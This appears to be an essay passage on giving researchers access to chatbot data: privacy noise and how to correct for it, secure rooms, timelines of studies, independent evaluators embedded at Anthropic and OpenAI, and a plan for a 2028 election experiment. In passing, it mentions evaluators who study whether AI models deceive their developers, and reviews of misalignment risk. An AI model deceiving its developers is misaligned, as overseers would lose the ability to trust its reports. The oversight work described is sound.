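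Every published figure reveals a little more about the people in the data, so a company has to limit the number of figures or add more noise to each. In a formula from *Causal Inference with Corrupted Data* (2021), the noise in a table of averages grows with the number of variables and shrinks with the number of people behind each average. The noise therefore matters little in a large experiment with one main outcome. If 20,000 voters rate a candidate from 0 to 100 and ε is 1, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.007 points. By comparison, the chance error in the difference between two such groups would be about 0.25 points if individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25.

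Tamkin and colleagues thought such guarantees were difficult to apply to written descriptions of conversations. Liu, Cohen and colleagues at Google have since shown one way to do it. In *Urania* (2025), they group conversations and select keywords with differentially private methods, then describe each group from its keywords. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) uses the system to analyse real requests to Google's image generator, Nano Banana, although the researchers could not look at individual images or conversations.

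### Noise in the Facebook URLs dataset

Social Science One, which released the dataset, first planned to use k-anonymity, which makes each person's record look the same as at least k − 1 others. Privacy specialists objected that this gave no substantive guarantee, and the project switched to differential privacy. Kifer and colleagues, whose guidelines Facebook funded, explain that the company added random noise from a bell curve to its counts of views, clicks and other actions, so some published counts were negative. Changing those to zero would have made the averages too high.

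The privacy guarantee applied to single actions, such as one click on one link, rather than to everything a person had done. Facebook chose the amount of noise so that 99% of users would have nearly as much protection as under a guarantee covering all their actions, while the most active 1% would have less.

Noise in an outcome makes an estimate less precise, but noise in an explanatory variable also biases it. Suppose researchers want to know how voters' support for a candidate, Y, varies with Z, the number of political conversations they had with a chatbot. To protect users, the company supplies only X, which is Z plus noise. The researchers will then find

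Estimated slope = true slope × Var(Z) / [Var(Z) + Var(noise)]

If support rises by 0.5 points per conversation and Z has a variance of 16, adding noise with the same variance reduces the estimated slope to 0.5 × 16/32 = 0.25. The estimate is halved because half the variation in X is now random. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval but would not remove this bias. Evans and King (2022) warn in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* that, with several variables, noise can also exaggerate a relationship or reverse its sign.

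Fortunately, a company can reveal how much noise it added without weakening the protection, and researchers can then subtract the noise variance:

Corrected slope = Cov(X, Y) / [Var(X) − Var(noise)] = 8 / (32 − 16) = 0.5

For several variables, Evans and King (2020), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases, II*, write the correction as

β̃ = (X′X/n − S²)⁻¹ X′y/n

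This is the ordinary regression formula with one change. X now holds all the noisy variables for n people, y holds the outcomes, and S² is a table with the noise variances on its diagonal.

The correction removes the bias but doesn't recover the precision lost to the noise. In the example, if political conversations explain little of the variation in support, the corrected slope's standard error is about 1.4 times what the exact data would have given, which is equivalent to throwing away half the sample. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* says that ignoring the noise is usually a mistake, and the company built software to apply the correction.

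The corrected slope still shows only a correlation, since people who like a candidate may talk about politics more. In an experiment, the explanatory variable is each person's randomly assigned group. If the company keeps that variable exact during the calculation and adds noise only to the final averages, there is no such bias to correct.

### Secure rooms

A secure room, usually a remote computer system, lets researchers analyse individual records that they can't take away. They work inside it or send in code, and the host checks the results before releasing them. Advertisers use a version called a data clean room, which *HasTEE* (2023) describes as computing on user data and releasing only aggregated results. Because the code runs on exact records, the room itself doesn't bias the estimate. If the room has no internet connection, nobody inside can use an AI agent to search the web for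 the people in the data.

Researchers can also link records inside a clean room. OpenAI's economists used one to connect ChatGPT use to people's jobs and education. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) securely linked organisations' total ChatGPT use to the financial records of public companies. Linking surveys to platform data has a precedent in social media research. The American National Election Studies' *ANES 2020 Social Media Study Restricted-Use Facebook Supplemental Data* (2023) supplements a survey of voters with Facebook data.

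For the voter question, participants would first consent to having their data linked. The researchers would send the survey answers to an independent host, so OpenAI would never see anyone's political answers. OpenAI would send the host a record of which model each participant had, and the host would match the two datasets and remove the names. The researchers would test their code on made-up data with the same layout and then submit it to the host. They would get back an estimate, such as an effect of 1 point with an interval from 0.5 to 1.5, without ever seeing a conversation.

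Results can still reveal information about individuals. A researcher who gets the average answer for 1,000 people, and then the average for 999 of them, can work out the remaining person's answer. The host can refuse such pairs of requests or add a little noise to each result, but checking requests takes time.

Who runs the room also affects whether researchers can keep their analysis confidential. Meta hosts the URLs dataset on its own platform, where researchers submit their queries. Kifer and colleagues note that researchers who download a table can keep their analysis confidential, and they could lose that confidentiality by working on a company's server. The University of Michigan's archive avoids this problem for the 2020 election study because researchers work in the university's enclave rather than on Meta's servers. But in any room, researchers still depend on the company to supply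 complete data, and Facebook's URLs dataset was missing users.

| Protection | Linking to surveys | Following people over time | Checking by a second team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum group sizes | Only if the company links the records before grouping them | Only if the company tracks people before grouping them; otherwise only group totals can be compared | The team can reanalyse the published groups but can't check how the company formed them |
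| Added noise | Easiest if the company links the records before adding noise | Possible, but each new set of results needs more noise | Easy, because many teams can use the same noisy figures |
| Secure room | Yes, with participants' consent | Yes, if the host keeps the same code for each person | Yes, if the host keeps the data and admits the team |

A developer can combine protections by letting researchers link and analyse exact records in a secure room, then applying noise or minimum group sizes only to the results that leave it.

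### Is privacy a pretext?

Companies also have self-interested reasons to withhold data. Tamkin and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, acknowledge that competition discourages developers from releasing usage data even when doing so would serve the public. Nicholas says companies may not want to reveal unsavoury uses of their products. Critics therefore suspect that privacy is often an excuse. They can cite New York University's Ad Observer, which Facebook shut down partly on privacy grounds, although the US Federal Trade Commission said its order did not require the shutdown.

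Social Science One's experience shows how hard it is to tell which privacy restrictions are necessary. Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, who led the project, wrote in their 2020 announcement of the URLs dataset that work they had expected to take two months took twenty, mostly because of Facebook's "increasingly conservative views of privacy and the law". Facebook sometimes argued that European law and its own agreement with the Federal Trade Commission barred researchers from analysing individual records, even without names. King and Persily disagreed. They thought that grouping the data by link, vetting the researchers and monitoring their work would be enough, and they accepted differential privacy largely to end the deadlock.

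But Facebook had good reason to be cautious after the Cambridge Analytica affair. The academic Aleksandr Kogan had built a personality quiz that about 270,000 Facebook users installed. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data about their friends, and the company later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people. Kogan passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

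*Statistically Valid Inferences from Privacy Protected Data* (King, 2020) recounts that King was visiting Facebook to ask for data when the Cambridge Analytica story broke in March 2018, and that three days later he was asked to study the 2016 election. The scandal made Facebook more willing to support research but more afraid of sharing data. The company later paid a $5 billion fine. King and Persily concede that they would not have faced the consequences if they had misread the law. They want regulators to define clearly legal ways to share data with researchers and to require companies to use them.

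Facebook lost control of user data once it had left the platform, which is how Cambridge Analytica got it. That is a strong argument against giving researchers files of individual conversations, but not against letting them work in an independently run secure room that releases only checked results. A developer that also refuses this kind of access should have to explain which privacy risk remains.

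## Building an arrangement that is credible and fast enough

Analyzing data in a secure room can protect users without making an estimate less accurate. But most outside studies have been slow, and an estimate is of little use if it arrives years after the election or the model it describes.

| Route | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership with experiments (Meta) | End of the experiments, December 2020 | First papers, July 2023 | 31 months |
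| Experiment without the company (X) | Final surveys, about September 2023 | Paper, February 2026 | 29 months |
| Partnership limited to logs (Anthropic) | Start of work with the outside groups, February 2026 | First results, August 2026 | 6 months |
| Legal request (EU) | Opening of the process, October 2025 | No known delivery of data by mid-September 2026 | More than 10 months |

### Where the time goes

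The X experiment shows how long academic work can take even when no company is involved. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) submitted their paper to *Nature* on 16 December 2024, about 15 months after the final surveys. The journal accepted it on 4 January 2026 and published it six weeks later. Analysis and writing, perhaps including attempts at other journals, took about half the time between the final surveys and publication, and peer review and revision took most of the rest.

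Meta's partners also had to wait for the company to prepare the data and read their drafts. Their first papers took only about two months longer than the X paper, so the company's involvement may not have been the main cause of the delay, although the partnership had a much larger team.

Anthropic's six months include the design of the studies. The first results came about three months after the last conversations in the sample, but the outside groups didn't survey anyone and received finished tables. The speed also meant that the outside groups couldn't refine their questions by running them many times over several weeks, as Anthropic's own researchers do. Each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

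Under EU law, much of the wait comes before the research begins. If the researcher studying the 2027 French election got her data that August, after a dispute, and then took as long as the X team, her paper would appear in January 2030.

Chatbot models change much faster than this. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026 and Opus 4.8 six weeks later. METR published a review about Opus 4.6 in March and one about Opus 5.5 in September. At one release every six weeks, a company would release about 20 models in the time it took to publish a paper like the one on X.

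An old result can still be useful if it concerns a behaviour that newer models share. Suppose a study finds that voters change their minds when a chatbot volunteers an opinion about a candidate. Researchers can ask each new model the same questions to see whether it also volunteers opinions. If the study had found only that one named model shifted voters' preferences by a point, researchers could infer little about its successor.

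Researchers can also do some of the work earlier. Some journals review a study's design before the fieldwork and agree to publish the result whatever it is. If the researchers have also registered their main analysis and tested the code on made-up data, they can have an estimate within days of getting the final survey, and they can release it before a journal publishes the study. Piccardi and colleagues released their paper on hostile posts within months of the experiment, the year before *Science* published it.

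### How the routes compare

The fastest routes have serious weaknesses. The ratings below are rough judgements based on how each route has worked so far.

| Route | Independence | Realism | Power to randomise | Link to outcomes | Rare harms | Speed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership with experiments | Fair | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Slow | High |
| Partnership limited to logs | Fair | Strong | None | None | Weak | Fast | Moderate |
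| Legal request | Strong | Strong | None | Fair | Fair | Slow | Moderate |
| Data donation | Strong | Strong | None | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Own experiment on the real product | Strong | Fair | Fair | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Own substitute chatbot | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak | Fast | Low |

Some of these ratings depend on choices that researchers or companies could change. A partnership is rated strong on rare harms only if the company enrols far more people than Meta did in 2020. Logs from Anthropic's pilot are rated weak on rare harms because the company leaves out small groups. Data obtained through a legal request can be linked to people's opinions only if a survey was already running.

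Only a partnership combines realism with large-scale randomisation, so it makes sense to try making partnerships faster and more independent, while keeping another route ready in case the company refuses.

### Recording what changed

Bagchi and colleagues want platforms to disclose major changes consistently. They point out that the academics in the 2020 study preregistered their design, whereas platforms don't register algorithm changes at all. The public still doesn't know the exact timing and effects of most of Facebook's 63 emergency measures. A chatbot's change log could give the date of each change, the share of users who got it, and its purpose.

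Companies may object that such a log would help competitors or people trying to bypass safeguards. They could publish the dates immediately and leave the details with an independent body until they are no longer sensitive. A log could also go unread. Nicholas cites scholars who complain that transparency schemes often leave oversight to watchdogs with little money. The log would be most useful to researchers running an experiment, who could check their results against it each week.

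Researchers can't use a log to put new questions to an old model, so they would also need archived versions. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, notes that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. She also warns that testing only the model can miss the effect of the software around it. An archive would therefore have to include the hidden instructions, search tools and memory settings. Companies guard their weights closely, so researchers would probably have to send their questions to an archived model on the company's servers.

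### Preparing comparisons in advance

If OpenAI kept one in 1,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users off a new feature, the holdout would contain 1.2 million people. A permanent holdout could reveal effects that build up over many months, which a two-week product test would miss.

But withholding every improvement from the same people indefinitely would be unfair. Some of them would also switch to a rival, and those who stayed would no longer be comparable with everyone else. Replacing each person after six months would reduce both problems, though researchers could then measure effects over only six months.

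A randomised launch requires less from the company. Everyone gets the new model, but a random half gets it a few weeks later. That delay is long enough to measure how the model changes what people ask it, but probably not how it changes their friendships or their politics.

Both designs need a standing survey panel to measure what users think. Such a panel would be expensive, and people who answer questions about politics every month may start to pay more attention to politics. This wouldn't bias the comparison between the two groups, since both would answer the same questions, but it would make the participants less like ordinary voters.

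### Limiting the company's influence

Third-party funding would make researchers less dependent on the company they study. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says Anthropic thinks the money for outside evaluators who check its models' safety should eventually come from a pooled fund or from government. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators.

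A fund that AI companies pay into could still avoid questions that all of them dislike. Government money is also a problem in an election study, because the governing party has an interest in the result. Funding from a mix of foundations and public research councils seems safer. Formal independence also achieves little without money, and Ohme and Seiling list funding among the early problems with the EU's right of access.

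Someone other than the company can also choose the researchers, as EU regulators already do for legal requests. In Britain, the expert group on social media data wants an independent body, set up by law, to act as an intermediary between platforms and researchers. Boutopoulou explains that this would take longer than the group's other proposals because someone must first decide how to govern, fund and build it.

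The Center for Humane Technology wants AI companies to build a shared system that lets researchers query their data. It would be modeled on Sentinel, a US drug-safety system in which hospitals and insurers keep their own health records, and researchers submit queries and receive only the answers. The shared system would replace one-off partnerships, which researchers often need inside contacts to arrange, and would let researchers compare rival chatbots. But the companies would have to agree to build it, and it could answer causal questions only if they also ran experiments.

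A fixed publication date would make it harder to suppress an unwelcome result. The contract would require the main estimate to appear on that date, even if the company disliked it and no journal had accepted the paper. Researchers who worry about making mistakes under deadline pressure could limit the first release to the analysis they registered and add exploratory work when it is ready.

Researchers who work without the company's cooperation need legal protection instead. Nicholas wants lawmakers to protect tools that users install to donate their chats, even if the company hasn't authorised the tools. The British group proposes clearer guidance in the short term and, later, a legal safe harbour for researchers who automatically collect public data from platforms. Careless or dishonest data collectors could claim to be doing research, so the law would need some test of who qualifies, but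 a stricter test would make honest researchers wait longer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

AI developers have recently begun to let outsiders work inside their offices. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a six-person team from METR now has access similar to an employee's. The team can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic has told its staff to share information with team members as they would with a colleague working on the same risks.

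Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, but it also decides what falls into those categories. METR is allowed to tell readers what access it had. But evaluators with Anthropic's lowest level of access need the company's approval to publish.

A company's formal right to redact a review is a poor guide to how much it will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), working for METR, wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, in which they agreed that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low but credited the models' limited abilities more than the company's safeguards.

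Anthropic removed far more from METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

A study of voters would contain fewer secrets of this kind, because knowing that two groups of users differ in opinion wouldn't help a rival train a model. But the company would be more tempted to protect its reputation, so the contract should bar it from redacting the main estimate and its confidence interval.

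OpenAI announced four outside assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and their terms differ:

- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve the staff and can request redactions, and that Transluce can't publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment. It will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.
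- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has a team of six there for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.
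- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some findings as it goes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind and set its own priorities within the agreed access.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

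Gyges (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that the company can't take away. The terms Anthropic announced a month later don't answer the objection about authority. An evaluator who depends on an invitation can inform the public, but can't make the company do anything, as a regulator could.

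These evaluators study whether models are safe to build and use, not how chatbots affect people's opinions or friendships. METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, which presumably covers the conversations a social scientist would need.

Still, an embedded social scientist could solve a problem that Meta's academic partners had in 2020, when they didn't know which data to ask for. She could find out which experiments the company was running, check that it assigned users at random, and compare the change log with the company's internal records, all without reading anyone's conversations.

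### A plan for the 2028 US election

Suppose researchers want to know how ChatGPT's answers about candidates affect the US presidential election on 7 November 2028. From 1 September until the polls close, half of a group of consenting users keep the ordinary ChatGPT. The other half get a restricted version that explains how to register and vote but answers questions about candidates and policies with a link to a nonpartisan voter guide. The estimand is the effect of having the ordinary version rather than the restricted one on the share of these participants who vote for the Democrat.

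A group of foundations pays for the study and appoints a committee to choose the academics. A survey organisation acts as host, assigning participants at random and keeping the key, the list of who is in which group. OpenAI learns only which version to give each account and never sees the survey answers. The academics see two groups labelled A and B, and the host tells them which is which only after they have finalised their code.

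OpenAI invites people through a message in ChatGPT, and the host enrols 150,000. At the 1.3% consent rate of Meta's Facebook study, this would take about 11.5 million invitations. If a fifth of the participants drop out, 60,000 remain in each group. Suppose voters are evenly divided and their answers in August have a correlation of 0.8 with their final ones:

MDE ≈ 2.8 × √(2/60,000) × √(1 − 0.8²) ≈ 0.0097 standard deviations

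This is about half a percentage point. If only a fifth of participants ask about the candidates, and the others are unaffected, it corresponds to an effect of 2.4 points on those who ask. Fees of $20 per person would total about $3 million, on top of the cost of running the surveys.

| Date | Work | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | The committee chooses the academics. The host recruits a separate backup panel of 25,000. | Names, budget and the request to OpenAI |
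| 1 March 2028 | Deadline for OpenAI to sign | The contract, or the refusal |
| May 2028 | A journal reviews the design, and the host tests the system on 2,000 people. | The registered analysis plan |
| August 2028 | The host enrols participants, surveys them and assigns them to groups. | The number in each group |
| 1 September to 7 November | Both versions run. Each week the host surveys a different random tenth of the participants. | Dates of changes to ChatGPT |
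| 8 to 30 November | The host surveys everyone about their vote. | The number who dropped out of each group |
| 15 December | The academics run the registered analysis. | The main estimate and its interval |
| 7 February 2029 | The academics finish their checks, and the host sends de-identified data to an archive. | The full report, code and change log |

Nobody publishes results before the polls close, because the results could influence the campaign and the participants. An independent safety board sees the weekly figures and can stop the study early. OpenAI gets each report two weeks before publication and can point out personal or confidential information. The host decides what to remove, and OpenAI can't delay publication. The host also checks the voting records of participants who consented. Some states may not have complete records by February, so the turnout results may have to come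 later.

To check that OpenAI doesn't treat participants specially, the host runs test accounts inside and outside the study and sends the same questions from each account every day. If the ordinary version gives more balanced answers inside the study than outside it, the academics will know that the result doesn't apply to the ChatGPT the public uses.

### If the company changes the model or refuses

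OpenAI may well release a new model in October. The contract allows this if OpenAI changes both versions at the same time and tells the host within a day. The comparison would still be fair, but the result would apply to a mixture of two models. If the release came halfway through, the academics could compare the weekly surveys before and after it. With 30,000 people per group in each half, they could detect a change of about one percentage point in the effect.

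If OpenAI changes only one version, the groups differ in more than their political answers. The academics can still report how the two versions affected votes, but they can't attribute any difference to the missing answers. If OpenAI restores the missing answers early, as Meta ended its political ads early in 2020, the academics report both the surveys completed before then and the planned comparison of votes.

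If OpenAI refuses to take part, the host uses the backup panel of people who use a chatbot but don't normally ask it about politics. In September the researchers pay a random half to discuss their ballot with whichever chatbot they use, and participants can donate those conversations. If 20,000 people stay to the end, the minimum detectable effect is about 1.2 points with the same adjustment for earlier answers. If half of those offered payment have conversations they wouldn't otherwise have had, this corresponds to a minimum detectable effect of 2.4 points among them.

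The backup study measures a different effect from the main one, but it covers Gemini and Claude as well as ChatGPT, so it's worth running even if OpenAI agrees to the main study. OpenAI would then know that refusing would make a study less precise but wouldn't prevent one.

Neither experiment would capture effects that pass between friends. The surveys should also ask whether people with the restricted ChatGPT turned to Gemini instead.

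### Objections a company might raise

When nobody knows whether giving or withholding answers about the candidates serves voters better, assigning each to half of the volunteers is easier to defend than imposing either on everyone. Google's 2024 block on election questions in Gemini applied to everyone, so there was no control group to show whether it helped. OpenAI could object that it is wrong to withhold useful answers from 75,000 voters, but the participants have agreed to this, can leave at any time, and can still look up the candidates elsewhere.

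The objection is much stronger for safety features. If a company has good evidence that an update helps suicidal users, it shouldn't hold the update back for research. Researchers could compare two promising versions of the update, or use a staged release if the company can't give it to everyone at once.

The company might also worry that the study would change votes. If the restricted version shifted support by half a percentage point among the 75,000 people who had it, the net change would be about 375 votes, spread across the country. The risk is small but not zero, because a few hundred votes can decide a state, so the safety board could limit enrolment in the closest states. The company already takes a far larger risk whenever it changes how ChatGPT discusses candidates with all its users.

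A company may be more worried about its reputation. If OpenAI takes part and its rivals don't, the headlines will be about ChatGPT, even if Gemini changes more votes. The Center for Humane Technology expects some companies to hesitate to share data if their competitors aren't sharing theirs. A company that measures a harm also creates evidence that plaintiffs can use, as Meta found with Project Mercury.

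No contract with a single company can fully solve this. Several companies could run the same experiment and publish on the same day, or a law could require all of them to take part. The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which is some precedent for a joint commitment. An agreement to test how chatbots affect voters would have to go further and require the companies to change what some of their users see.
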